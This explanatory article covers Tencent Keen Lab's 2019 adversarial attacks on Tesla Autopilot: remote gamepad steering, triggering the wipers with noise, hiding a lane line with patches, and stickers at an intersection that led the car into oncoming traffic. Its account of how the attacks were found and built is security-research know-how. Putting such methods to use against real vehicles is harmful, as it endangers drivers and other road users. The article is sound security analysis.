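# Tencent Keen Lab's 2019 fake lane stickers and Tesla Autopilot

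## Keen Lab, Tesla Autopilot and the 2019 report

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported that a few small stickers on the road could send a Tesla into the wrong lane. The team placed the stickers at an intersection and drove a Model S towards them with Autosteer on, the function that keeps the car in its lane. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of the lane line, and the car followed them into the oncoming lane. The team's paper, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), describes the test and also covers an attempt to hide a real lane line from the car, a way to set off the wipers in dry weather and a way to steer a hacked Tesla with a game controller.

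### Keen Lab's earlier work on Tesla cars

Keen Lab began researching connected cars in 2015, and in September 2016 it announced that it could control a Model S remotely, whether the car was stationary or moving. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016), the car was unmodified and had the latest firmware. Nie, Liu and Du explained in *Free-Fall* (2017) that the team got in over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, then went through several onboard computers to reach the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands to parts such as the brakes and door locks. Fortune (2016) reported that, a day after the announcement, Tesla said it had patched the flaws.

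That same month Tesla introduced code signing, which checks that new firmware comes from the manufacturer. Less than a year later, the team bypassed the check in a second attack, announced in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), and again sent commands of its choice to the car's control units. For the video it made a Model X put on a light show. It could also open the doors and trunk and work the brakes, according to Shen (2017), in *This Tesla Investor’s Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X*. The investor in that headline was Tencent, the lab's parent company, which owned part of Tesla. Both times the lab reported the flaws to Tesla before publishing.

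At the Black Hat USA security conference, Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented *Over-the-Air* (2018), a talk on the 2017 attack that added a remote break-in to the Autopilot computer, which runs Autopilot's vision and control software. To their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated that before. This work led to the 2019 lane tests. By then the team had root privilege on the Autopilot computer, meaning unrestricted control of its operating system, and wanted to know what an intruder with that much control could do to a moving car. The 2019 report therefore opens with network messages and a gamepad, before it gets to the stickers that people remember.

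### Autopilot and its driver in 2018

Autopilot in 2018 was a set of driver-assistance functions, two of which together drove the car along its lane. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver set and slowed the car to keep a chosen gap behind slower traffic. Autosteer steered to keep the car centred between the lane lines, and worked only with the cruise control on. This description comes from *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Autopilot also included self-parking and lane changes that the driver had to confirm.

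Systems of this kind are Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the scale, calls Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation". The car steers and controls its speed at the same time, and the driver stays responsible for everything that happens. According to a chart in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever the features are on, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and must supervise the features constantly.

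Tesla demanded the same of its customers. The 2018 owner's manual for the Model S called Autosteer a beta feature and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use it only on highways and limited-access roads, not on city streets. One warning bears on the sticker test: "Never depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path." A limited-access road has no intersections of the kind Keen Lab used, so the test probably fell outside the conditions for which Tesla said it had designed Autosteer. But the manual's requirements for switching Autosteer on concerned speed, lane markings and the distance to any car in front, not the type of road. With no car ahead, the driver had to be doing at least 18 mph (30 km/h) on a road with visible lines.

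The car checked that the driver was still there by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a warning, then sounded one, and finally slowed to a stop. In the car from the crash report, which had an older generation of Autopilot hardware than Keen Lab's car, the first warning came after two minutes at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, or after three minutes when following one. Tesla used different timings for newer hardware. After an earlier crash in Florida, the NTSB had already judged steering-wheel force a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

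Autosteer had also left its lane without an attacker's involvement. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot drifted left out of its lane on a California highway, entered the paved wedge in front of an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributed the crash to the limitations of the system, which had steered the car into the wedge, and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because of a game on his phone.

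### Adversarial examples and black boxes

For its tests of the wipers and lane recognition, Keen Lab borrowed an idea from machine-learning research: the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. The lab introduces the idea with a well-known picture from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). A neural network labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then add a very faint pattern of noise to the photograph. It looks the same to a person, but the network now labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

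Random noise of the same strength would hardly ever do this. The pattern works because its makers calculated, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the network towards the wrong answer. That calculation is easy for someone who has the network's internal numbers. Tesla's network was harder to attack because Keen Lab had to treat it as a black box, observing its inputs and outputs without knowing its inner workings. Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to make it faster, and had compiled some of its layers into a private format that the team could not read.

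Researchers have ways round this, and Tencent Keen Security Lab tried several. One is to estimate the missing calculation by changing the input a little, again and again, and watching how the output moves. Another is to train a substitute network that behaves like the original, attack the substitute, and hope that the same picture fools both. Both need a great deal of computation, and every trial had to go to the car and back, which took at least a second. (A camera frame has 1280 by 960 pixels. To nudge each of them once, at a second a time, would take two weeks.)

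The team chose particle swarm optimisation, which needs no knowledge of the network. It starts with 50 random noise patterns, adds each to the camera image and uses the car's network to score the result. Each pattern then shifts partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version found among all 50. The score climbs over repeated rounds and then levels off.

"Black box" can mislead here because it describes the neural network, not the team's access to the computer around it. With root privilege, the lab could insert its own images where camera frames enter the network and read the exact score that came out, neither of which an attacker at the roadside can do.

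### The three findings

Of the report's three findings, only remote steering needed a hacked car. After taking control of the Autopilot computer, the team altered the program that passes steering commands to the power steering so that a gamepad set the angle in each command. The gamepad was linked to a mobile device, from which the car fetched the commands over Wi-Fi or 3G.

How much control the attacker had over the steering depended on what the car was doing. The team could steer without limits when the car was parked or travelling fast on cruise control. Just after the driver had shifted from reverse to drive, the computer seemed to treat the car as parking itself, and the gamepad worked at around 8 km/h. For ordinary driving without cruise control, the lab wrote only that the steering could be compromised "by one chance", and did not explain the phrase. In its announcement of 29 March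 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab said more strongly that the gamepad could control the steering even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. The detailed account supports this for a parked or slow car, but offers little evidence for a car at speed under manual control.

The team tested the wipers before moving on to the lanes. Most cars at the time sensed rain with a small optical sensor on the windscreen. Tesla instead used a camera with a very wide view and a small neural network, which scored how likely the glass was to be wet from 0 to 1. The wipers were a convenient first target because the software did little more than compare this score with a threshold and send them a command. The team digitally added noise it could hardly see to a dry image, raising the score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, against a threshold of around 0.25. When it uploaded the altered image with the wipers set to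 automatic, they started wiping very fast.

An attacker outside the car cannot adjust every pixel of a real scene, so the team first confined the noise to a patch. The patch still pushed the score past the threshold, but the team could not reproduce it faithfully in front of a real camera. Instead of transferring digital noise, it then put a screen in the camera's view and used optimisation to choose pictures for the screen, guided by the car's own score. Scattered black and white dots barely changed the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-generated texture that resembles water or stone set off the wipers. Keen Lab suggested that an attacker could show such a picture at the roadside, or on one of the advertising screens that Chinese taxis carry in the rear window. In the demonstration, according to Tesla, the screen was a television directly in front of the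 windscreen. That is a much easier position to attack from, and the lab reported no trial with a taxi or a roadside display.

The third finding concerned lane recognition. In a lane-hiding test on the road, the lab could make the car miss a real lane line only by using patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. In a fake-lane test, the small stickers at the intersection were enough to make the car detect a line where there was none.

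Tencent Keen Security Lab states that neither the wiper test nor the lane tests required the attacker to break into the victim's car. The attack reaches the car through its camera, so someone putting stickers on the road needs no password or software flaw, and a security patch like those Tesla issued in 2016 and 2017 would not stop them. But the lab had root privilege on its own car, and used it to work out how the software handled camera images and to test alterations digitally before trying them on the ground. The tests therefore show that an attack was easy to carry out once somebody had found it, but they show less about how easily an outsider without access to the computer would have found it.

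### The test car

The report lists one research target, a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Tesla's version numbers begin with the year and week, according to Not Tesla App's *What do Tesla software version numbers mean?*, so 2018.6.1 dates from about February 2018. The software was therefore about thirteen months old when the lab published its results.

Those months mattered because a large change to Autopilot followed almost at once. By 17 March 2018, when BGR published *New videos show off Tesla’s improved Autopilot performance on winding roads* (2018), owners already had the next major version, 2018.10.4. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI, called it a "fairly extensive rewrite". It had a new and heavier neural network, and owners noticed a clear improvement in lane detection, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot keeps impressing owners with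 its latest software update* reported. A year before anyone read about the stickers, then, Tesla had begun to replace the network that Keen Lab fooled. The new network would not necessarily have ignored the stickers. Better detection of faint or broken lines might even make a car more likely to accept a few stickers as a line, and the lab published no test on a later version that would settle the question.

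Keen Lab probably had little choice of software version. Its method of gaining root privilege worked on 2018.6.1, but Tesla fixed the vulnerability in mid-2018 with release 2018.24. On that release or a later one, the team would have needed a new exploit before it could feed its own images to the network again.

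## How Autopilot found lanes in a camera image

Tesla had not encrypted the Autopilot computer's firmware, so the team could read the compiled programs to work out what each part did. They also watched the parts run in the car. One program, named "vision", processed the images from all the cameras and produced a description of the lanes, which the rest of the software used to steer.

Tencent Keen Security Lab does not promise that its reconstruction matches Tesla's original design. This caution is justified because Tesla had removed many of the labels that make compiled code readable, and the data structure that managed the cameras, networks and detectors took up more than 400 megabytes. The team traced the lane recognition process through the program and did not examine much of the rest.

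### Which camera mattered

The Model S had three forward-facing cameras: a wide-angle "fisheye", a "main" camera and a "narrow" one with a tighter view. All three sent images to the vision program, and it was not clear which of them lane detection used. Jing, Tang and colleagues, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Keen Lab and Pennsylvania State University, found out by covering the lenses (*Too Good to Be Safe*, 2021). They used the same car model and software version as the 2019 team.

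Keen Lab stopped the car in front of an obvious lane line, so the software would be certain to detect something, and covered the cameras in different combinations. With one or two cameras uncovered, lane pixels appeared only when the main camera was among them. With all three uncovered, the output was identical to what the main camera produced alone. So the software used only the main camera to detect lanes. The test was limited to one scene with a parked car, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

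Someone laying stickers therefore had to fool only one camera. The narrow camera covered the same road but did not affect where the software detected lane lines. Its other uses are less clear. In *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*, an analysis of Tesla's network files on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, the member jimmy_d concluded that Autopilot used both the main and the narrow camera for driving at the time.

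### Preparing the frame

The main camera's frames were 1280 by 960 pixels, with a 16-bit number for each pixel. The lab thought the sensor recorded 12 bits, or 4,096 levels of brightness, and had red, blue and clear filters instead of the usual red, green and blue. The software passed each frame on and saved a copy for diagnosis and product improvement. The team got its raw images from these copies.

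The program first removed a few rows, which probably carried only sensor diagnostics, from the top and bottom of the raw data. It then applied tone mapping, which compressed the camera's very wide range of brightness, from sunlit concrete to the shadow under a bridge, into the narrower range that the neural network was built for.

Tone mapping took in the raw frame and produced several versions of it. One was the compressed image, and another marked the boundaries between light and dark areas. A third may have been a smoothed copy, but the team could not extract it to check. Tone mapping processed brightness and did not detect lanes, so it could not reject a false line. It did affect how strongly a pale mark stood out from the asphalt in the image that reached the network.

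### One network with many outputs

The lab was surprised that a single neural network handled most of Autopilot's vision tasks. The network took in the prepared image and produced results for many tasks at once, including lane detection. The wipers used a separate small network.

Sharing a network in this way saves computation. In a 2019 talk, transcribed as *post Tesla Karpathy Pytorch*, Andrej Karpathy said that Tesla had almost a hundred visual tasks and too little computing power to run a separate network for each, so many tasks shared one "backbone" and branched off at the end. He was describing later software than the version the lab studied, but the principle was the same.

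Forum members had also been studying the network from the outside. According to a description that S4WRXTTCS posted on Tesla Motors Club, the network in an earlier release, 40.1, took in one image of 640 by 416 pixels with two colour channels, probably red and grey, which would suit a sensor with red and clear filters. The network worked internally at a much lower resolution, 160 by 104, then enlarged its results. It produced 16 greyscale images, each a different interpretation of the scene. None could serve directly as a steering command, so another part of the software had to process the images and choose an action.

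For lanes, the network output a lane map, an image of 640 by 416 pixels. Each pixel held a 32-bit number for the likelihood that the spot lay on a lane line. Displayed as a picture, the map was mostly black, with bright streaks where the network had found lines.

The software could first reject a false line here, by giving it low values. According to jimmy_d, the network in this generation of the software received one frame at a time, so it could not compare a mark with what had been there a moment earlier. Any such comparison had to happen at a later stage.

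Tesla rewrote Autopilot's neural network again after March 2018. When version 9 came out that autumn, jimmy_d found files for a much larger network that took full-resolution frames in pairs and used the same internal numbers for all eight cameras. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla’s New Autopilot Neural Net is a ‘Monster’* (2018) brought the discovery to a wider audience. The files do not prove that customers' cars drove on this network, but the lab's description of 2018.6.1 is clearly no guide to how a later Tesla found its lanes.

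### From bright pixels to lines

A lane map is a picture made of 266,240 separate numbers, and it doesn't record which bright pixels belong to the same line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that all lane detectors that classify an image pixel by pixel have this drawback and need a further step to extract curves from the result. Other designs avoid some of this work by assuming that a lane line runs roughly in the direction of travel and crosses each row of the image only about once.

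In Tesla's software the further step was a series of short routines on the graphics processor. The lab's account of them amounts to a flow chart:

1. Blur the edges in the lane map.
2. Add a mask along the edges of the lanes.
3. Find lanes with the help of a virtual grid.
4. Add control points to each lane.
5. Process the lanes further and filter out false positives.
6. Collect the lanes that remain and determine their type.

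The grid routine turned the blurred and masked picture into candidate lines. The lab did not explain how the grid worked, but it must have been meant to link bright areas that lay in a plausible sequence. A lone bright spot would presumably not have produced a line, but a short row of spots might have. Blurring may have helped, since it merges neighbouring spots.

The software used control points to turn each candidate into a curve. The lab compares them to paths in SVG, a format for computer drawings in which a few points define a whole line. After this routine, the software worked from a list of curves instead of pixels. A curve drawn through a few marks looked much like one drawn through a long painted line.

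The fifth routine was meant to reject false lines, but the lab did not report what the routine tested for. It could have compared a candidate's length, width or curvature with those of real lane lines, or its distance from the neighbouring line, and each of these tests would have caught a different sort of fake. The lab's account therefore does not explain why a few stickers passed. The final routine sorted the remaining lanes into types. The lab did not list these either, though solid and broken lines would be natural ones.

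### The map and the controller

Several parts of the software used the finished lanes. One was the lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting out of lane. Another built a map of the car's surroundings and updated it as the car drove. The lab calls this map a real-time "HD-Map", but it is different from the detailed road maps that some companies survey in advance. Other parts of the program could query it, for instance to get the distance between two objects.

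To put a lane on this map, the software had to convert positions in an image into positions on the road. It used calibration values, some describing the camera's optics and some its position on the car, and it corrected the distortion of the lens. The geometry is that of a pinhole camera, which Jing and colleagues set out for their own tests. Take a point that lies X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. Its column u and row v in the image are

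u = F<sub>x</sub> · X/Z + c<sub>x</sub>

v = c<sub>y</sub> − F<sub>y</sub> · Y/Z

where c<sub>x</sub> and c<sub>y</sub> mark the centre of the image, and F<sub>x</sub> and F<sub>y</sub> are focal lengths in pixels, which come from calibrating the camera.

Suppose both focal lengths are 1,000 pixels and the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road, pointing straight ahead. These are round numbers for illustration, not Tesla's. A mark on the road 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears 200 pixels right of the image centre and 140 pixels below it. If the mark is 20 metres ahead and still 2 metres to the right, it appears 100 pixels right of the centre and 70 pixels below it.

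Going from the image back to the road is harder, because a point in one image could be a small thing nearby or a large thing far away. The usual solution is to assume that the road is flat, so a point 140 pixels below the centre must be 10 metres ahead. The lab found a function with "flat world distance" in its name, which suggests that Tesla made the same assumption. The assumption is correct for a sticker, which lies flat on the road like paint, so its position on the map would not look suspicious.

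Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the software also strictly checked some important parameters of the map at this stage to prevent incorrect detections. It recorded the position of the road's shoulders, a history of the lanes and a history of lane changes, and passed tracking information to the controller. The network had no such history. The software could have used its records to discount a line that appeared suddenly, but the lab did not establish that it compared new lines with them.

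The last stage, the controller, took in the tracking information, located the car on the map and issued driving instructions to suit the surroundings. It sent these to the program that the team had altered for its gamepad. A controller could reject a line that every earlier stage had accepted, for example because the line led somewhere a car should not go.

The lab did not analyse the controller. It reasoned that the controller had no direct contact with the sensors, so anyone who could change what the camera recorded could change the car's path. Treating the controller as a black box is enough for showing that an attack works. It is a weaker basis for explaining why the attack worked, as the lab did later when it claimed that steering relied on lane vision alone.

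### Swapping the picture

Once the team had worked out this much of the pipeline, they could use the same method they had used on the wipers. They inserted their own image at the tone-mapping stage and read out the lane map instead of a rain score.

The two pictures were hard to find among everything else in the graphics processor's memory. Jing and colleagues describe in their own study how they found them, mostly by size. They knew that a camera frame had 1280 by 960 pixels but not how many bits each pixel took, so they calculated the frame size for every possibility from 1 bit to 32. Then they logged the blocks of data that the program copied to the graphics processor. Only one of the 32 sizes appeared in the log, 2,457,600 bytes, which meant 16 bits per pixel.

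The researchers had more help finding the lane map, because a file on the car described the network's layers and gave the dimensions of its outputs. A lane map had to occupy 1,064,960 bytes. They found where the program reserved exactly that much memory, but they still had to learn when it held the finished map. The program started routines on the graphics processor from 75 places in its code, so they saved the contents of the memory after each routine and looked at the results until they saw lanes.

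Once the swap worked, the team could test markings with the car parked. They took a frame that the car's own camera had recorded, drew a mark on the road in it, passed it to the software and checked the resulting lane map. If no line appeared, they moved the mark and tried again. On a real road, they would have had to lay stickers, drive up to them and peel them off for each attempt, and the light and the car's position would have varied slightly each time. In the parked car, only the mark in the picture changed, so any change in the lane map had to come from the mark. A computer could also make the changes automatically, and both teams searched for effective markings this way.

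To alter the right part of a picture, the 2019 team needed to know which camera pixels corresponded to a line in the lane map. The two images differ in size and shape. The team found by experiment that they matched if it added 48 blank rows above the lane map and 16 below it, which brought its height from 416 to 480, and then doubled the height and width to get 960 by 1280.

For example, the extra rows at the top move the value at row 200, column 320 of the lane map down to row 248. Doubling then puts it at about row 496, column 640 of the camera image. The position is approximate because each value in the lane map covers a block of two pixels by two. This point is centred horizontally and 16 pixels below the middle of the image. With the round numbers used above for the camera, it would be a spot on the road nearly 90 metres straight ahead.

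The blank rows probably represent parts of the picture that the network never received. Halving the width and height of a camera frame gives 640 by 480, and cutting 48 rows from the top and 16 from the bottom leaves 640 by 416, the input size that the forum members had read from the network files. If so, Autopilot did not use the top 96 rows or the bottom 32 rows of the camera image to find lanes.

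Jing and colleagues described their marks in centimetres on the road instead of pixels. They corrected for the lens and used the pinhole equations to work out which pixels a strip of a given size and position would cover. They then brightened those pixels, since lane paint is usually lighter than the road. When a mark worked in the edited image, they already had the measurements for the real sticker.

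The swap had one limitation. Judging by its name, the variable that the 2019 team read held the lane map just after blurring. The grid, the filter for false positives, the checks on the internal map and the controller came later. A bright streak in the lane map therefore meant that the network had classified a mark as a line, but later stages could still have rejected it. To find out whether they would, the team had to put real markings on a road and see how the car responded.

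## The attempt to hide a real lane line

The lab first tried to stop Autopilot from recognising a real lane line by making small changes to the road that a driver would overlook. It called this the "eliminate lane attack".

Tencent Keen Security Lab wanted to make small changes to a lane line that would stop Tesla's software from detecting it while people could still see it. Lane recognition also fails when something disturbs the camera or covers the line, such as black paint, but the lab ruled out this "blinding attack" because it had nothing to do with the quality of Tesla's algorithm. A person cannot see a painted-over line either. The lab also thought it would be difficult to disable the camera of a car that was being driven.

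### Noise on the left line

The team began by replacing camera pictures with altered ones and checking the lane map. Most of the 1.2 million pixels in a frame are irrelevant to where a lane line is, so the team changed only the line and the area around it. It altered this area repeatedly using several optimisation algorithms, which it did not name. The team wanted a picture that looked almost the same as the original but produced a lane map without the line.

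Strong noise on the left line made it vanish from the lane map, but also changed the picture a great deal. With weaker noise in the same place, the lane map was almost the same as for the untouched picture. The lab gave no figures for the strength of the noise or for the values left in the lane map, so it is unclear how much noise was needed to hide the line.

The team had fooled the wipers much more easily, with noise it could hardly see. Part of the reason may be that the wiper noise covered the whole frame, where tiny changes to many pixels can add up. The noise in the lane test was confined to a narrow strip, and that strip contained bright paint on dark asphalt, which is a very clear signal.

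### From pixels to patches

Even the strong noise was of no direct use on a road. For the illustrative camera in the previous section, one pixel covers an area of road about 1 centimetre wide and 7 centimetres long at a distance of 10 metres, and about 2 centimetres wide and 29 centimetres long at 20 metres. A lane line 15 centimetres wide fills nearly 800 pixels between those two distances, so someone copying the noise onto the road would have to paint a rectangle for each pixel, each in its own shade.

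The rectangles would also line up with their intended pixels from only one position of the car. If the car rolled forward half a metre, the near end of the pattern would move down the picture by about seven rows of pixels. Jing and colleagues add that lens distortion makes it hard to work out exactly where on the road a given pixel belongs.

A physical adversarial example also has to work in changing light and from many angles, as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) notes. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs, set them up along a test track and drove past in a car with a commercial sign-recognition system. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it, and those did so on almost every lap. This suggests that such attacks can be a real threat, although the paper notes that some researchers had concluded otherwise because of the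 varying angles and light. But the team needed fairly aggressive changes for the effect to survive resizing and printing. A sign is also an easier target than a lane line, because it faces the camera while the road lies almost edge-on.

Keen Lab therefore gave up control of single pixels and modified its optimisation method to produce patches of a certain size and shape. It also added a perspective transformation to make the patches look as they would on the ground. This correction is large. With the same illustrative camera, a patch 20 centimetres wide and 1 metre long is about 20 pixels wide and 13 high in the picture if it starts 10 metres away, but 10 pixels wide and only 3 high if it starts 20 metres away. Without the correction, the algorithm could have settled on a shape that worked in the picture but didn't match anything a person would lay on a road.

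Morgulis and colleagues designed their signs using expectation over transformation, a method that tests each candidate under many random changes of angle, size and brightness and looks for one that does well on average. Keen Lab did not say whether it had optimised its patches for more than one viewpoint. If it used a single picture, the patches might have needed to be larger than they otherwise would to work from a real car, or they might have worked only from near the camera's original position.

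The patches worked, at least in the digital picture. When the team placed them around the left line, the line disappeared from the lane map, as it had with the strong noise. Unlike the noise, the patches were something the team could copy.

### Patches on a real road

The team laid patches around the left line of a real lane, following the digital example. The car's central display, which shows the lanes Autopilot has recognised, then showed only the right line.

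This result goes beyond the digital tests because the display presumably showed the output of the later routines, which the image swap had not tested. Those routines could in principle have restored a weakened line from the parts that remained, but evidently they did not.

However, the patches failed the other half of the aim, which was to go unnoticed by drivers. Tencent Keen Security Lab wrote that this was the smallest change it had made, but that it was still "too conspicuous" because a driver would find it hard not to notice. This was the team's own opinion, and it did not report asking any drivers, though it may have seen no need to for patches this obvious.

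The lab's very short account of the road test omits the number of trials, how many of them succeeded, the distance at which the line disappeared, and the lighting. It also omits the size and number of the patches and how much of the original paint they left visible. This last omission matters because patches that hid much of the paint would come close to covering the line, which the lab had ruled out as a test of the software.

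It is also unclear whether the car was moving when the line vanished, or how long the line went undetected. As a car approaches, the patches look different in every frame. Losing the line for a moment might make little difference if the car's software also keeps a history of the lanes, but losing it for several seconds would be more serious.

There is no evidence that the car steered differently. The lab did not say whether Autosteer was on. If it was, the car might have held its course using the right-hand line, which it still recognised, or Autosteer might have handed control back to the driver. The test showed that the software could fail to detect a real line, but not that an attacker could use this method to push a car out of its lane.

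Press accounts misreported the test in several ways. Felton (2019), in *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers*, wrote that the researchers blurred the left markings and that the system "easily recognized this", but omitted that the line had disappeared. Business Insider reported both that Tesla's computer coped easily and that Autopilot stopped recognising the line. Dellinger, in *Tiny red stickers managed to trick Tesla's Autopilot software*, described the noise on the lane markings and the stickers at the intersection as parts of one attack that made the car change lanes.

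The claim that the lane was blurred seems to be a misunderstanding, and it spread beyond the press. Morgulis and colleagues also describe an "aggressive blur" applied to the lane. The lab wrote of noise and patches, and mentioned blurring only as a step in Tesla's own processing of the lane map. The lab's announcement could not have cleared this up, because its summary of the lane research covered only the fake lane.

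### The verdict and a guess at the cause

The lab concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition had "good robustness" and would be difficult for an attacker to disable in a moving Tesla with unobtrusive markings. The claim of robustness is broad for one based on a failed search. The team was searching a slow black box, and it did not say how many pictures or road scenes it had tried. Its results are good evidence that an inconspicuous way to hide a line was hard to find with these methods, but weaker evidence that none existed.

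The question was still open two years later, when Jing and colleagues listed attacks on real lane lines as future work. They suggested covering part of a line with dark markings or adding marks to change its shape. Changing the shape might be more dangerous, since the car would still have a line to follow.

The verdict also applied only to ordinary conditions, which the lab defined as the absence of strong light, rain, snow, sand and dust. Business Insider reported that Teslas kept a good sense of lane direction even in bad light or bad weather, which the lab had not claimed. Worn paint may also have confused Autopilot without an attack. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, several Autopilot accidents "have been blamed on poor lane markings", though the article does not identify the crashes or who blamed the markings.

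Robustness to markings on the road is also little evidence of protection against an attacker who can reach the software before it gets to the car. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attacker who tampers with the pictures used to train a lane detector. The trained detector works normally until a particular object comes into view, then stops reporting any lane lines, which the paper calls a "lane disappearance attack". This attacker needs access to the training data and knowledge of the model, whereas the one Keen Lab imagined needed only access to a road and something to stick on it.

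The lab suspected that the line was hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many abnormal lane lines, including broken and partly covered ones. This was a guess, since the team had the finished network but not the pictures Tesla had used to train it. Leftlane News kept the uncertainty by writing "presumably", while Futurism stated as fact that Tesla had trained Autopilot to accept broken and fading lines.

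Tesla's description of its methods is consistent with the guess. In an April 2019 talk, transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Andrej Karpathy explained that people marked the lane lines in each training picture by hand. A random selection of pictures would mostly show ordinary highway driving, so Tesla looked for harder scenes, such as wet roads at night, shadows, construction sites and large objects that filled most of the view. If the network did badly in tunnels, for example, Tesla could collect more pictures of tunnels from its customers' cars, have people label them and train the network again.

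A network trained this way could well learn to detect a line despite patches on it. When the person labelling a picture draws a half-hidden line as a whole one, the network learns to fill in the missing part. But Karpathy was speaking more than a year after Tesla had released the software in Keen Lab's car, and his examples of difficult lane scenes did not include worn paint. A simpler explanation is that lane lines are long, and a few metres of visible paint may be enough for the network to find one, whatever pictures it was trained on. To tell the two explanations apart, the lab would have needed a second network trained without damaged lines.

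The guess still gave the team the idea for the opposite experiment. A network that could recognise a line from incomplete evidence might also mistake a few small marks for a line where there was none.

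## The fake lane that led into oncoming traffic

Tencent Keen Security Lab then tried to make the car accept a few inconspicuous marks on the ground as a lane. Detecting lane lines involves a trade-off, because a worn line may be only a few pale fragments with asphalt between them. Software that accepts these fragments as a line will also accept other pale fragments that happen to lie in a row. Stricter software would reject those, but it would also miss some worn lines. Better training can reduce the problem, but not where a worn line and other marks look the same to the camera.

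The lab also thought that misleading a car could sometimes be more dangerous than stopping it from recognising a lane. It did not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. A car that loses a line can follow the other one, slow down or hand control back to the driver, but detecting a false line triggers none of these responses, so the car keeps steering.

### Three squares in a camera picture

The team began with the image swap it had used in the lane-hiding test. It added three tiny squares to the road in a picture from the car's camera and fed the picture to the vision software, which recognised the squares as a lane "with a high degree of confidence".

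The lab gave no figure for this confidence, although it had reported the wiper scores to four decimal places. Presumably the lane map showed a bright streak where the squares were. The lab also left out the squares' size, brightness and spacing, and mentioned no other arrangement. The three squares may have been the team's first attempt or the best of several hundred, and two might have worked as well.

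A square in the picture covers a long, narrow strip of road. With the illustrative camera used earlier, a square of 10 by 10 pixels whose near edge is 10 metres away covers a strip 10 centimetres wide and 77 centimetres long. At 20 metres, the strip is 20 centimetres wide and 3.3 metres long. Three such strips in a row somewhat resemble a broken lane line, which makes the network's mistake less surprising. A real sticker 10 centimetres square would be 10 pixels wide and little more than 1 pixel high in the picture at 10 metres. The lab did not explain how it derived the stickers from the squares, and the stickers may have had a quite different shape.

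As in the lane-hiding test, the lane map showed only that the network had detected the marks as a lane line, so the team still had to test them on a road.

### The drive across the intersection

For the road test, the team pasted small stickers on the ground in an intersection and drove the Model S towards them with Autosteer on. According to the lab, the car mistook the stickers for the continuation of its right-hand lane line and ignored the real left-hand line on the far side. In the middle of the intersection, it mistook that left-hand line for its right-hand line, so it drove into the oncoming lane.

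In a sketch of the layout, a two-way road runs up the page, with traffic on the right, and a second road crosses it. The car comes from the bottom in the right-hand lane, with the centre line on its left and another line on its right. Both lines stop at the intersection and resume on the other side, so the correct path is straight up the page. The stickers form a row of dashes that starts where the car's right-hand line stops and slants left across the intersection towards the point where the centre line resumes. A car that keeps the stickers on its right, at the usual distance, comes out on the wrong side of the centre line.

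The lab published a diagram but no measurements. By its account, the fake line began as the car's right-hand line and led to the centre line, so it must have slanted one lane to the left. If the lanes were 3.5 metres wide and the intersection 20 metres across, the line would have slanted at about 10 degrees. A car in the middle of its lane would enter the intersection 1.75 metres to the right of the centre line and leave it 1.75 metres to the left. A real road might well bend this gently at a junction where the two sides don't quite line up.

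With the same numbers, one painted line could change sides in the camera's picture as the car crosses the intersection. When the car enters, the point where the centre line resumes is 20 metres ahead and 1.75 metres to the left, which puts it about 90 pixels left of the middle of the illustrative camera's picture. Halfway across, the car has moved left and is pointing 10 degrees to the left, so the same point is about 175 pixels right of the middle. Software that sorted lines by their side of the picture would now treat the centre line as the right-hand edge of the car's lane. The lab did not establish that Tesla's software worked this way, but the result would match the lab's description.

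From here on, the attack no longer needed the stickers. The oncoming lane normally has a line on either side and is about as wide as the correct one, so real paint could keep the car in it. Jing and colleagues describe the centre line changing roles in the same way in their own crossroads test. The car recognised it first as its left-hand line and later as its right-hand line, and ended up 5.1 metres off course.

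Keen Lab's evidence for the individual steps is weaker than its evidence for the outcome. It published a video of the demonstration and a photograph taken from inside the car during the test, but no lane maps from the drive. It also described what the car "would" do at each point in the intersection, as if explaining a plan, though this may only reflect the lab's English. The account of which line the car mistook for which is best read as the lab's interpretation of the path the car took.

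Morgulis and colleagues were more sceptical, writing in July 2019 that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane in real driving conditions. They were wrong if they meant that the lab had tested it only on pictures, but the claim was fair if they meant ordinary traffic with a driver who did not know about the stickers, since the lab claimed no such test.

### Why an intersection matters

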